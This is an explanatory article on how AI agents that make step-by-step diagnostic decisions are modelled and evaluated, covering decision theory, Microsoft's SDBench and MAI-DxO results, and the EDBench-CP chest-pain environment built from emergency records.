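# Safety and reliability of AI agents that make sequential clinical decisions in electronic health records

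## Medical decisions as a sequence of choices

An electronic health record is the software and data that staff at a clinic or hospital use to keep and act on a patient's notes, results, orders and prescriptions. A typical record holds the patient's medical history, medication, allergies, immunizations, vital signs, laboratory results, X-rays and other images, billing information, and personal details such as age and weight. Some of this is stored in fixed fields, so a program can look up a potassium level by its code and date. Much of the rest is free text in which physicians describe the patient's complaints and their own assessment.

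Physicians also give their instructions through the record. The hospital's network sends orders for blood counts to the laboratory, drugs to the pharmacy, and scans to radiology. Electronic ordering is faster than paper and makes copying errors and duplicate orders less likely.

A computer program reads the record by retrieving such entries, often through FHIR, the standard format and interface for exchanging health data. It writes to the record by adding an entry, such as a note, an order, or a prescription. If a program misstates a potassium level on screen, the physician may notice the error, but if it writes an order for intravenous potassium, a pharmacist and a nurse begin acting on it, and too much potassium can stop the heart. Hospitals can reduce this risk by holding each order as a draft until a clinician signs it, though the protection then depends heavily on how carefully the clinician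 reads the order.

### One answer or many steps

An AI agent takes a series of actions, choosing each based on the results of earlier ones. Most clinical agents now under study make these choices using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. The same model can also answer a single question, which is how researchers mostly tested medical AI for years. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two tasks. In a licensing exam, the model receives a complete case description and a short list of answers, whereas an emergency physician starts with a complaint and a triage record, chooses which examinations and tests to do and in what order, and judges when the evidence is good enough to stop.

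A model can do well on one-turn exam questions and still be poor at the sequence of decisions a physician makes. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) lists faults that one-turn questions can hide, including settling on a diagnosis too early, ordering tests indiscriminately and clinging to a first guess. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap by testing models on the same general-practice patients under different conditions. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points on average when models had to ask for the patient's history instead of receiving it in the opening text, and by another 7.0 points when they also had to order their own tests.

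Chen and colleagues allow their agents six actions: ask, examine, test, diagnose, treat and refer. A seventh choice is when to stop, which is sometimes a separate action and sometimes part of the last diagnosis, treatment or referral. Every choice costs money, takes time and carries some risk to the patient, in proportions that differ greatly from one choice to another.

| Choice | What it does | Money | Time | Patient safety |
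|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Brings out symptoms, past illness, medication | Part of the visit | Minutes | No direct risk; a misleading answer can send the search astray |
| Examine | Brings findings from the patient's body | Part of the visit | Minutes | Little direct risk |
| Test | Returns a laboratory value, tracing, image or tissue report | A few dollars to thousands | Minutes to weeks | Needles, radiation, biopsies; false alarms that lead to needless treatment |
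| Diagnose | Commits later care to one explanation | Little in itself | Little in itself | A wrong name steers treatment the wrong way |
| Treat | Starts a drug or procedure | The price of the treatment | Days to years | Side effects, and sometimes the loss of a better option |
| Refer | Hands the patient to a specialist | The specialist's fee | Often weeks of waiting | The disease may advance during the wait |
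| Stop | Ends the search | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever the agent has not looked for stays hidden |

Nori and colleagues measure the burden of each choice in dollars, because a test's price also tends to reflect how invasive and slow it is. This is a reasonable first approximation, and they concede that a practical agent would have to weigh risk, discomfort and delay separately. The approximation is worst when the cheapest choice is to do nothing, because waiting adds nothing to the bill but can kill a patient whose aorta is tearing.

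### Hidden disease and the Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a series of choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a numerical reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on the current state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over an episode, meaning one patient case from the first information to the final decision.

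Summing rewards over the whole episode matters in medicine because an action such as a scan only adds expense when it is ordered, and its benefit comes later, through better treatment. Chen and colleagues use a constrained version of the model, which sets limits on harm and other undesirable outcomes so that a high reward cannot compensate for exceeding them.

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The agent cannot see the patient's disease, which would be the natural choice of state. It sees a cough, a temperature or a shadow on an X-ray, each of which several diseases could produce.

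One way round the problem is to let the state be whatever the agent has found out so far. That is the approach of *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011). The available actions are the tests that nobody has yet performed, plus every possible diagnosis. Because the true disease y lies outside the state, the cost of making diagnosis f is an average:

expected cost of f = Σ P(y | s) · MC(f, y)

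Here MC(f, y) is the cost of diagnosing f in a patient who has y, and P(y | s) is the probability of y given the results so far. The sum is over all diseases.

Real diseases often change during testing, which that model does not allow for. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) uses patient management as its opening example of a harder problem, in which the physician is uncertain both about what disease the patient has now and about how it will develop. A patient arrives with complaints that could indicate several diseases, and the physician can wait, order tests or go straight to a radical treatment such as surgery. If the physician waits, the disease may pass the point at which a treatment would have worked. The wrong treatment may make the patient worse or rule out the right one.

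A partially observable Markov decision process handles both by adding observations, which are imperfect signs of the hidden state. In place of the state, the decision-maker carries a belief state b, a list giving the probability of every possible condition. After action a and observation o, the new probability of condition s is

b′(s) = β · P(o | s, a) · Σ P(s | a, r) · b(r)

The sum runs over the conditions r that the patient may have been in at the previous step, and updates the old belief for any change in the disease since then. The term P(o | s, a) then gives more weight to the conditions that would make the new result likely. The factor β rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

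The formula is easy to write down but hard to use, because it needs the probability of every change and every result. Real clinical data rarely supply these probabilities, as *OICycle* (2026) notes before replacing them with a learned update rule. Observations can also be missing. In about 30% of the data used in *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Simulating Clinical Decision-Making* (2013), the clinician chose a treatment without a current outcome rating, so the model had to infer the belief from earlier ratings. The number of possible plans also grows very quickly. In *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Gorry (1967) calculated that ten diseases with one specific test each allow about 30,000 different sequences of five tests.

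Language-model agents bypass these obstacles without solving them. Hauskrecht shows that the full history of actions and observations, together with the starting belief, can always replace the hidden state. For a language model, that history is the transcript. In Wu and colleagues' environment, the model receives everything that has happened so far, writes a short interpretation and names its next action. The model itself is the policy, so nobody has to supply a table of probabilities. However, nobody can read off the probability that the model in effect gives to a heart attack, and the practical way to evaluate the policy is to run it on many cases.

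### When to treat and when to test

What would a good policy do? For a single disease and a single treatment there is an exact answer. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treating a patient who has it brings a benefit B, compared with leaving the same patient untreated. Treating a patient who does not have it does a harm H. On average, then, treatment is worth pB − (1 − p)H, while withholding it counts as zero. The two are equal at

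p* = H / (H + B)

Treating a patient is better than withholding treatment if the probability of disease is above a threshold, p*, and worse if it is below. Pauker and Kassirer published this treatment threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Under this rule, doctors should give a very effective and fairly harmless drug to many patients who probably do not have the disease.

In an invented case, the probability of disease is 20%, treating a sick patient gains 10 units of health, and treating a healthy one loses 2. The threshold for treatment is 2/12, or about 17%, so treatment is slightly better than no treatment for this patient. Among 100 such patients, treating everybody gains 200 units from the 20 who are sick and loses 160 from the 80 who are healthy, for a net gain of 40 units, or 0.4 per patient.

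A test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the sick) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of the healthy) would flag 18 of the 20 sick patients and, wrongly, 8 of the 80 healthy ones. Treating only those 26 gains 180 units and loses 16, an average net gain of 1.64 per patient across all 100. The test is therefore worth 1.64 − 0.4 = 1.24 units per patient, and the agent should order it if its price, delay and risk total less than that.

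All of the 1.24 comes from the negative results, because a test has value only if it can change what the agent does next. After a positive result, the agent treats, as it would have done without the test. After a negative result, the probability of disease drops to about 3%, so treatment is no longer sensible. Withholding it spares 72 healthy people unnecessary treatment but leaves 2 sick people untreated.

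Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, turned this reasoning into a rule with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician should withhold treatment without testing below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. If the burden of the test in the invented case is half a unit, the thresholds are about 8% and 46%. If the burden is more than 1.33 units, no patient should be tested, whatever the probability of disease.

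The agent can use the same calculation to decide when to stop testing. Assume it could repeat the test and that the errors of the two runs were independent. After a first positive result, the probability of disease is 69%. A negative second result would lower it to 20%, which is still above the treatment threshold. The agent would treat either way, so the repeat is worth nothing. After a first negative result, a repeat is worth about 0.05 units, so little that hardly any real test would be worth repeating.

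The same principle applies when there are many diseases and tests, but it requires more calculation. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) define the net value of a test by comparing decisions with and without its result. For each possible result, they subtract the value of keeping the present decision from the value of the best decision given that result. They then average these differences, weighted by the probability of each result, and subtract the cost of the test. Their program, Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, recommended the observation with the highest net value and advised stopping when none had a net value above zero.

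Pathfinder looked only one test ahead, evaluating each test as if a diagnosis had to follow immediately. This shortcut can fail when two tests are useless alone but valuable together. Heckerman and colleagues thought it seldom did much harm in practice, but their only evidence for Pathfinder itself was their expert's favorable impression.

Choosing the units is harder, because B, H and the cost of the test have to share a scale. Heckerman and colleagues converted everything into chances of death. Their expert, Nathwani, was willing to pay about $20 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Anything he would pay $100 to avoid, such as a course of antibiotics, therefore counted as a five-in-a-million risk of death. Another patient might give quite different answers. Heckerman and colleagues found that changing these values could considerably change Pathfinder's choice of diagnosis but had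 little effect on its choice of the next test, so they let it recommend tests but not diagnoses.

The invented case behaves the same way. Raising the harm of needless treatment from 2 units to 5 moves the threshold from 17% to 33%. Without a test, the right decision changes from treating to withholding treatment, but the value of the test only rises from 1.24 to 1.40. A fair guess is that an agent with somewhat wrong values will do more damage when it prescribes than when it chooses what to look at next.

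### Programs before language models

Computers did this kind of arithmetic in the 1960s. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) described a program that stored the probabilities linking diseases to their signs, revised the odds of each disease after every finding by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), and weighed the value of each further test against its cost. Gorry had already found, on congenital heart disease and bone tumors, that working step by step could substantially reduce the number of tests. A later system, Pathfinder, covered more than 60 diseases with over 14,000 probabilities, and about 200 pathologists were using its commercial version in the early 1990s. But such systems never became a normal part of medicine. The early ones assumed that findings occur independently of one another for a given disease, which is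 often false, and one group attributed a loss of accuracy to that assumption as the number of findings grew. Pathfinder's builders corrected this, but someone still had to get the probabilities from specialists. Nori and colleagues (2025), who include Pathfinder builder Eric Horvitz, name that labor as a main obstacle. Borst (1999), a commentary with the same title as the 1968 paper, reports that QMR, a large program for internal medicine, had taken more than 35 person-years to build and maintain. It adds that clinicians were reluctant to accept programs that asked silly questions, gave no explanation for their conclusions, or kept a busy doctor waiting. Language models remove much of the labor of entering knowledge because they learn it from text.

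### Simulated patients, gated evidence and AI graders

Testing an unproven policy on real patients would be unethical, so researchers build environments where mistakes harm no one. A simulated patient is usually a language model that answers the agent's questions from a case file. Chen and colleagues also give theirs a temperament and a memory, so an impatient or confused patient may leave out something important unless the agent asks about it directly. With gated evidence, the environment releases a finding only when the agent requests it. This reveals omissions, such as failing to order an electrocardiogram, that would stay hidden if the agent received the whole case at the start.

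String matching can't reliably grade free-text answers, because "NSTEMI" and "acute non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction" are names for the same type of heart attack. An AI grader is a language model that compares the agent's answer with the reference diagnosis using a written rubric. It can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it can also be consistently too lenient or too strict, so careful studies have physicians independently grade a sample.

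The reference may itself be unreliable. When it comes from a real record, it shows what one team of doctors concluded or did. *ClinEnv* (2026), a test environment built from hospital admissions, warns that a clinically reasonable alternative may be scored as incorrect.

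## Asking and testing at a price: Microsoft's diagnostic agent

A published case report contains results only for the tests that the patient's doctors ordered. An agent working through the same case will request others, and the test environment's designers must decide what to return when no result exists. Microsoft faced this problem when it built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which measures how often an agent reaches the right diagnosis and how much it spends. Alongside the benchmark, the company developed its own agent, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO).

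### From case report to episode

The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes puzzling cases from Massachusetts General Hospital as teaching exercises. Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a rare tumor.

An episode opens with two or three sentences about the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in the hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The agent can then ask any number of questions and order any number of tests, but it can give only one diagnosis, which ends the episode.

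A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the gatekeeper and answers the agent's requests. It has access to the whole article, including the final diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules. It reports findings without interpreting them and withholds each scan until the agent orders it. If a single finding would settle the diagnosis, the agent has to order the exact test that shows it. The gatekeeper rejects vague requests, so the agent has to order a complete blood count, for example, rather than "blood work".

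### Invented results for unrecorded tests

In early trials, a significant fraction of requests concerned details or tests that the article did not mention. The gatekeeper at first replied that the result was not available, which gave the agent a clue that the real doctors had not sought that information. These replies also discouraged sensible routes to the diagnosis that the doctors had not taken. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper make up a realistic result, consistent with the rest of the case, and present it exactly like a real one.

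In one published transcript that labels which answers were real, MAI-DxO made 21 requests about a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swollen legs, and thickened tissue around her kidneys, heart and large blood vessels. The gatekeeper invented the answers to 12 of those requests.

The agent first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that thickens and scars organs, and ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The gatekeeper invented a normal result, and the agent moved the disease from first to third in its ranking. It now ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first, a rare condition in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues. The agent then ordered a needle biopsy from beside the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones, and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. The gatekeeper invented the biopsy and X-ray reports, which both showed typical signs of Erdheim-Chester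 disease. Only the mutation result came from the article. The agent correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease.

The weakness of this method is that the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it writes a result. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and a real blood level can be normal in someone who has the disease. If invented results nearly always point to the correct diagnosis, tests are more reliable in the benchmark than in a hospital, and ordering them helps an agent more than it should. The agents that benefit most are probably those that order many tests the original doctors did not. The comparison with physicians is distorted less, because they used the same gatekeeper. The alternative is not to invent results, as in a later environment for chest pain, but then a missing result again gives the agent a clue.

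Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, real and invented, for leaks, unrequested findings and interpretation. The reviewers flagged eight (1.6%) and agreed after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis. Physicians diagnosing the cases made about 14 requests per case, so if flawed responses occur at random, roughly one in five of their episodes would contain one. The review did not measure whether invented results mislead as often as real ones.

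### Grading and pricing

The AI grader is another OpenAI model, o3. It has the full case file and scores each diagnosis on a five-point rubric that physicians wrote.

| Score | Agent's diagnosis compared with the published one |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same disease, or a more specific version of it |
| 4 | The right disease, with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong |
| 3 | The right general category, with a major error about cause or site, or an unrelated diagnosis added to a correct one |
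| 2 | Only superficial features in common |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on it would probably harm the patient |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The rule about added diagnoses stops an agent from scoring well by naming several diseases.

Microsoft's in-house physicians checked the grader by scoring 112 diagnoses themselves, 56 from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 56 from human doctors. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the agent's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The physicians and the grader disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the grader too strict. Even so few disagreements can pull kappa down to 0.70, because two graders who each pass 85% of answers will agree on about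 three-quarters of them by chance. The grader and the best agent both ran on o3, which could have led the grader to favor the agent's phrasing, but the check found no sign of this.

Each visit costs $300 and covers all questions and physical examination until the agent orders a test. Further questions after the result start a new visit. For each test, a language model finds the matching billing code and looks up the price in a 2023 list from a large US health system. This worked for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest.

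### Five roles for one model

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures around an existing language model. Nori and colleagues developed it mainly on GPT-4.1 and got their best results with o3. The model plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart.
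- Dr. Challenger argues against the favorite, points to findings that do not fit, and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would be just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel does not contradict itself.

The debate ends in one of the three actions that the benchmark allows: the panel asks up to five questions at a time, orders up to three tests at a time, or gives a diagnosis, which it does only if its certainty passes a threshold. In the Erdheim-Chester case, the discussion before the first tests is a few lines long. The panel lists three diseases and picks the IgG4 blood test as decisive and cheap. Dr. Challenger notes that bone disease would favor Erdheim-Chester but accepts that the blood test is quicker, and Dr. Stewardship approves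 the order. When the panel later names its diagnosis, it receives another prompt to check whether it is sure, with the option of asking more questions or ordering more tests before it commits.

Pathfinder calculated the value of each test from stored probabilities, whereas MAI-DxO assesses it through verbal argument. Nori and colleagues describe Dr. Hypothesis as updating probabilities in a Bayesian manner, but the transcript contains only a ranking without numbers, so a reader can follow the argument but cannot check whether a normal IgG4 level lowered the odds by the right amount.

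The agent comes in five versions that differ in how much they spend. The cheapest version answers from the opening sentences alone, and the second may ask questions but not order tests. The third has a budget tracker, a separate call to a language model that estimates the bill so far and the price of each proposed test, after which the panel can cancel orders. The fourth runs the full panel without a budget. The most expensive version, the ensemble, runs several such panels independently on the same patient and has a final panel choose among their answers. Its bill covers every test that any panel ordered, with an allowance for duplicates. Running the model costs about 15 cents per case, which is very little compared with the price of the tests.

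One case shows what the roles are for. A patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, among other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. In MAI-DxO's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of exposure to a poison in the hospital because of when the symptoms began. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols showed raised acetone, and the agent gave the correct diagnosis after spending $795.

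A good question is good value at these prices because it adds nothing to the $300 cost of a visit. But the developers chose the example, and their gatekeeper answers truthfully from a case file. A real patient in alcohol withdrawal might well deny drinking hand sanitizer. The reticent simulated patients that Chen and colleagues built for general practice would be a harder test of the same strategy.

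### The first results

To compare the agent with humans, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians typed their questions and orders into a chat window connected to the same gatekeeper. They worked only on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had not looked at while building the agent. They had no limit on time or the number of tests, but they could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source. Together they gave 764 diagnoses.

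| Who or what made the diagnosis | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, no outside sources | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Plain GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| Plain o3 | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician reached 41%, below plain GPT-4o, which was already an old model at the time. The agents' figures cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only 56. This doesn't inflate the agents' lead, since they tended to do better on those 56. MAI-DxO without a budget solved 47 of them (83.9%). With so few cases, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 91%, but even 72% is far above the physicians' scores.

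Most of the gap between AI and physicians already existed with plain o3, before Microsoft added its panel. Plain o3 solved 239 of 304 cases, compared with 243 for MAI-DxO with a budget, 249 for MAI-DxO without one, and 260 for the ensemble. On o3, the panel mainly saved money. The panel alone did not improve o3's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, though the ensemble did. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models from several companies was 11 percentage points.

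Even the cost saving is hard to attribute to the five roles. The prompt for plain o3 did not mention cost and told the model to make sure it asked enough questions and ordered enough tests, while MAI-DxO has a role devoted to limiting costs. Nori and colleagues did not test a single model instructed to be economical, and they did not remove the roles one by one. When they read cases where plain o3 and MAI-DxO disagreed, they found that MAI-DxO more often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course. That fits Dr. Challenger's purpose, but it is an impression from selected cases.

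The table also allows a rough estimate of what added accuracy costs. Without a budget, the agent solved six more cases but cost about $2,340 more per patient, or nearly $120,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. The ensemble solved another 11 cases at about $68,000 each. These figures are very uncertain because they rest on differences of six and 11 cases. Still, they show that higher accuracy is not automatically better here, since $68,000 may be a low price for diagnosing a treatable cancer but may bring very little benefit when the disease has no treatment.

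### The *Science* study

*Science* published a new version of the study on October 22, 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean article by 박 (2026), gives the detailed figures. MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the journal's cases, while physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% when they could use textbooks and internet search. On a new set of cases from emergency department records, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

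Microsoft tried the system with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The same report says the study's data show that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the panel adding to it. This agrees with the 2025 results. A hospital using a good current model without the panel would therefore probably get most of the accuracy, though perhaps not the savings.

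The 83% is slightly lower than the previous year's 85.5%, but the system did not necessarily get worse, because the two scores may come from different cases as well as different versions of the agent. The 85.5% was the ensemble's score on all 304 cases. On *SDBench*, the benchmark's public site, Nori, Daswani and colleagues now divide the cases into training, validation and test sets and exclude the training set from published results.

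Reports of MAI-DxO's cost disagree. IT之家 reports that it cost between a third and a half of what physicians spent, while 박 gives the same range relative to existing systems. The second reading would fit the 2025 figures, in which the budgeted agent cost about a third as much as plain o3 but only a fifth less than the physicians.

The *Science* paper also describes a case where a model missed the obvious, which 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and ended with an explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C level, and found scurvy. As in the hand sanitizer case, the decisive clue was in the patient's history,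 and the expensive tests distracted from it.

### How fair is the comparison?

The physicians in the first study were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, working on cases that a major journal had picked because they were difficult and instructive. In practice, a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, but the benchmark does not allow referrals. A doctor who would have sent the patient to the right clinic scored the same as one who had no idea. The physicians' 20% score therefore measures how well generalists diagnose difficult cases alone, which health systems do not ask them to do.

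Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the agent should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital's generalists and specialists. The *Science* version leaves that question open because, as IT之家 points out, it again included no specialists. A comparison without specialists is most relevant to places that have no specialist to refer patients to.

The doctors may also have tried less hard than they would for a real patient. They completed about 36 cases each and spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case, whereas the original patients had teams of doctors and, in many cases, days or weeks of investigation.

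The *Science* study deals much better with the ban on search. The ban was meant to keep doctors from finding the answers in the original articles, which are online. But practicing doctors do look things up, and when the later study allowed it, their accuracy rose from 22% to 36%, still 47 points below the agent's. If any of them found the original article, 36% overstates how well they would have done without it.

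The same ban was meant to keep physicians from finding published answers, but those answers may have been in a language model's training data. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues (2025) used the 56 recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. The agents did at least as well on these cases as on the older ones, so memorization does not explain the first result. This protection weakens with each new model. GPT-5.5's training data, for example, may extend past the publication of the same cases. The emergency records offer some protection because researchers need credentials and training to obtain them.

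Those records also partly address the complaint that the journal's cases are too unusual to be informative about ordinary medicine. They come from MIMIC-IV-ED, which covers about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019, according to PhysioNet, the archive that distributes it. The agent still led on these more typical patients, but by 33 points instead of 47.

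The physicians' 47% is odd, because hospitals would have noticed if emergency doctors misdiagnosed half of their common cases. The reference is one likely explanation. Nori and colleagues describe these cases as closer in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they know far more than anyone did in the emergency department. An emergency doctor's main job is to rule out what could kill the patient soon and decide who needs to be admitted, which a doctor can do well without naming the final diagnosis. The score is weak evidence of how well either the doctors or the agent would do that job.

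Neither set of cases is known to include healthy people. Every patient in the journal's series had a disease notable enough to publish, so an agent is not penalized for always suspecting something rare, and Nori and colleagues state that they could not measure false positives. The emergency cases appear to come from patients ill enough to be admitted, which would leave out the many whom doctors examine, reassure and send home. Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic with tiredness and five of them have a serious disease. An agent that scores 83% on SDBench could still order a $2,400 workup for one in ten of the others, spending about $240,000 on roughly 100 people who have nothing seriously wrong, some of whom would go on to have biopsies.

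A cheaper diagnosis can also place a greater burden on the patient. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on the 56 recent cases in two ways, once ordering tests in batches and once ordering them one at a time. Accuracy was 83.9% both ways, but the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991 when the agent could see each result before choosing the next test. Ordering tests one at a time is therefore better by SDBench's measures. In a clinic, however, each extra round can mean another needle and another wait for the laboratory, and a very sick patient may not have the time. Nori and colleagues therefore used batches for their main results, on the advice of clinicians.

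The current gatekeeper still invents a realistic result when the case file has none, so any advantage this gives an agent that orders unusual tests also affects the *Science* figures. Other researchers can now investigate this because Microsoft has published the benchmark's code and people with credentials can access the emergency cases. A useful first experiment would be to make a realistic share of the invented results misleading and measure how much accuracy each agent loses.

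### The study at Beth Israel Deaconess

The next step is a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. 박 reports that it has begun in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes it as planned. According to 字母榜, patients will interact with the system directly.

In a test with real patients, the agent would get the forgetful, frightened or evasive answers that doctors usually get, instead of the gatekeeper's orderly clinical language. Many of the patients would have nothing serious, which would make it possible to count false alarms. Test results would come with real errors and delays. Researchers could also follow the patients to see whether they fared any better, which the simulation did not establish, according to EconoTimes.

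The hospital also supplied the emergency records, which makes it easier to tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the move to live patients or from a different population. Good results there would not guarantee good results in a rural clinic with different patients and fewer machines. If the system only interviews patients while doctors order the tests they would have ordered anyway, the study will measure how well it asks questions, but its choice of tests will still have been tried only in simulation.

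## Emergency chest pain replayed from hospital records

Replaying a real patient's record avoids the need to invent test results. When the agent orders a blood test, it receives the value the hospital's laboratory reported at the time. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues published an environment that replays the records of emergency patients with chest pain, and used it to measure how often agents miss a disease that can kill within hours. Two earlier studies drew on records from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, but each covered a smaller part of an emergency doctor's task.

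*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIMIC-CDM, built from the records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain caused by appendicitis, diverticulitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder or pancreas. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed 58.8% of them correctly when it received all the findings at once, but only 45.5% when it had to request them. Two other models lost 11 and 13 points. All three models are long out of date. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, and the larger models it tested reached 82–88% while choosing their own tests. But a clinician had picked diseases that the available tests could identify, which makes the task easier than diagnosis in an emergency department.

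In the second study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 model the emergency notes of 76 patients at three fixed moments. At triage, when a nurse had recorded little more than the complaint and vital signs, o1 listed the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two physicians. On admission to a ward or intensive care, o1 reached 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%. By then the notes included the admitting doctors' own assessment and plan, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024).

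The emergency experiment cannot show whether o1 would have ordered too many tests or too few, because it never chose which tests the patients had. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur warns that a model might name the right diagnosis and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

### From hospital record to episode

Wu and colleagues' environment, EDBench-CP, contains 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain from MIMIC-IV, the archive that also supplied Microsoft's emergency cases. Chest pain is a suitable test because its causes range from acid reflux to a heart attack. The researchers did not select patients by disease, and the 94 most common diagnoses cover only half of the visits. They excluded injuries, transfers from other hospitals, patients whose stated complaint was already a diagnosis, and visits without an electrocardiogram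 (ECG).

The only full account of how the pain began is in the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay and often reveals the answer. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, therefore rewrote each history as a doctor could have recorded it when the patient arrived. It removed test results from 8,356 histories and diagnoses from 4,754. The model sometimes labeled a history clean when a revealing sentence remained, so a rule-based program checked every text.

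Subtler hints of the diagnosis probably remain. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that discharge summaries may omit distracting observations and rival explanations. A doctor who knows that the patient had a blood clot may write down the symptoms that fit a clot and forget the others, and rewriting the summary cannot restore them.

An episode begins with this history and the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs. At each step, the agent either makes one request or gives its diagnosis. After each request, the environment returns the recorded result and adds the price to a running total that the agent can see. Past history, physical examination and further vital signs are free. At US Medicare prices, an ECG costs $15, a chest X-ray $33, a blood draw $45, and a CT angiogram (a scan of the blood vessels in the chest) $281. The agent must give a diagnosis at the 20th step, because some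 agents would otherwise repeat the same order indefinitely.

In one episode, Qwen3.8-27B assessed a 55-year-old man who had had chest pain on walking for three weeks. It ordered an ECG and then a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The troponin was normal, but because a blood draw returns everything the laboratory measured in that sample, the agent also saw that his D-dimer, a sign of dissolving blood clots, was four times the upper limit. It then ordered a CT angiogram, which showed clots in the lung arteries, and correctly diagnosed a pulmonary embolism after four steps, at a cost of $341.

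The agent had not asked for the D-dimer. Presumably a doctor at Beth Israel had suspected a clot and ordered the test, and the agent benefited from that doctor's judgment. Replayed records contain many such traces of the original doctors' reasoning.

### Paying for tests that nobody ordered

When the agent requests a test that the real patient never had, EDBench-CP charges the full price and reports that no result is available, whereas SDBench invents a result. The charge penalizes some good decisions. For example, an agent that sensibly requests a second troponin test pays $45 and gets no result if the patient's doctors ordered only one.

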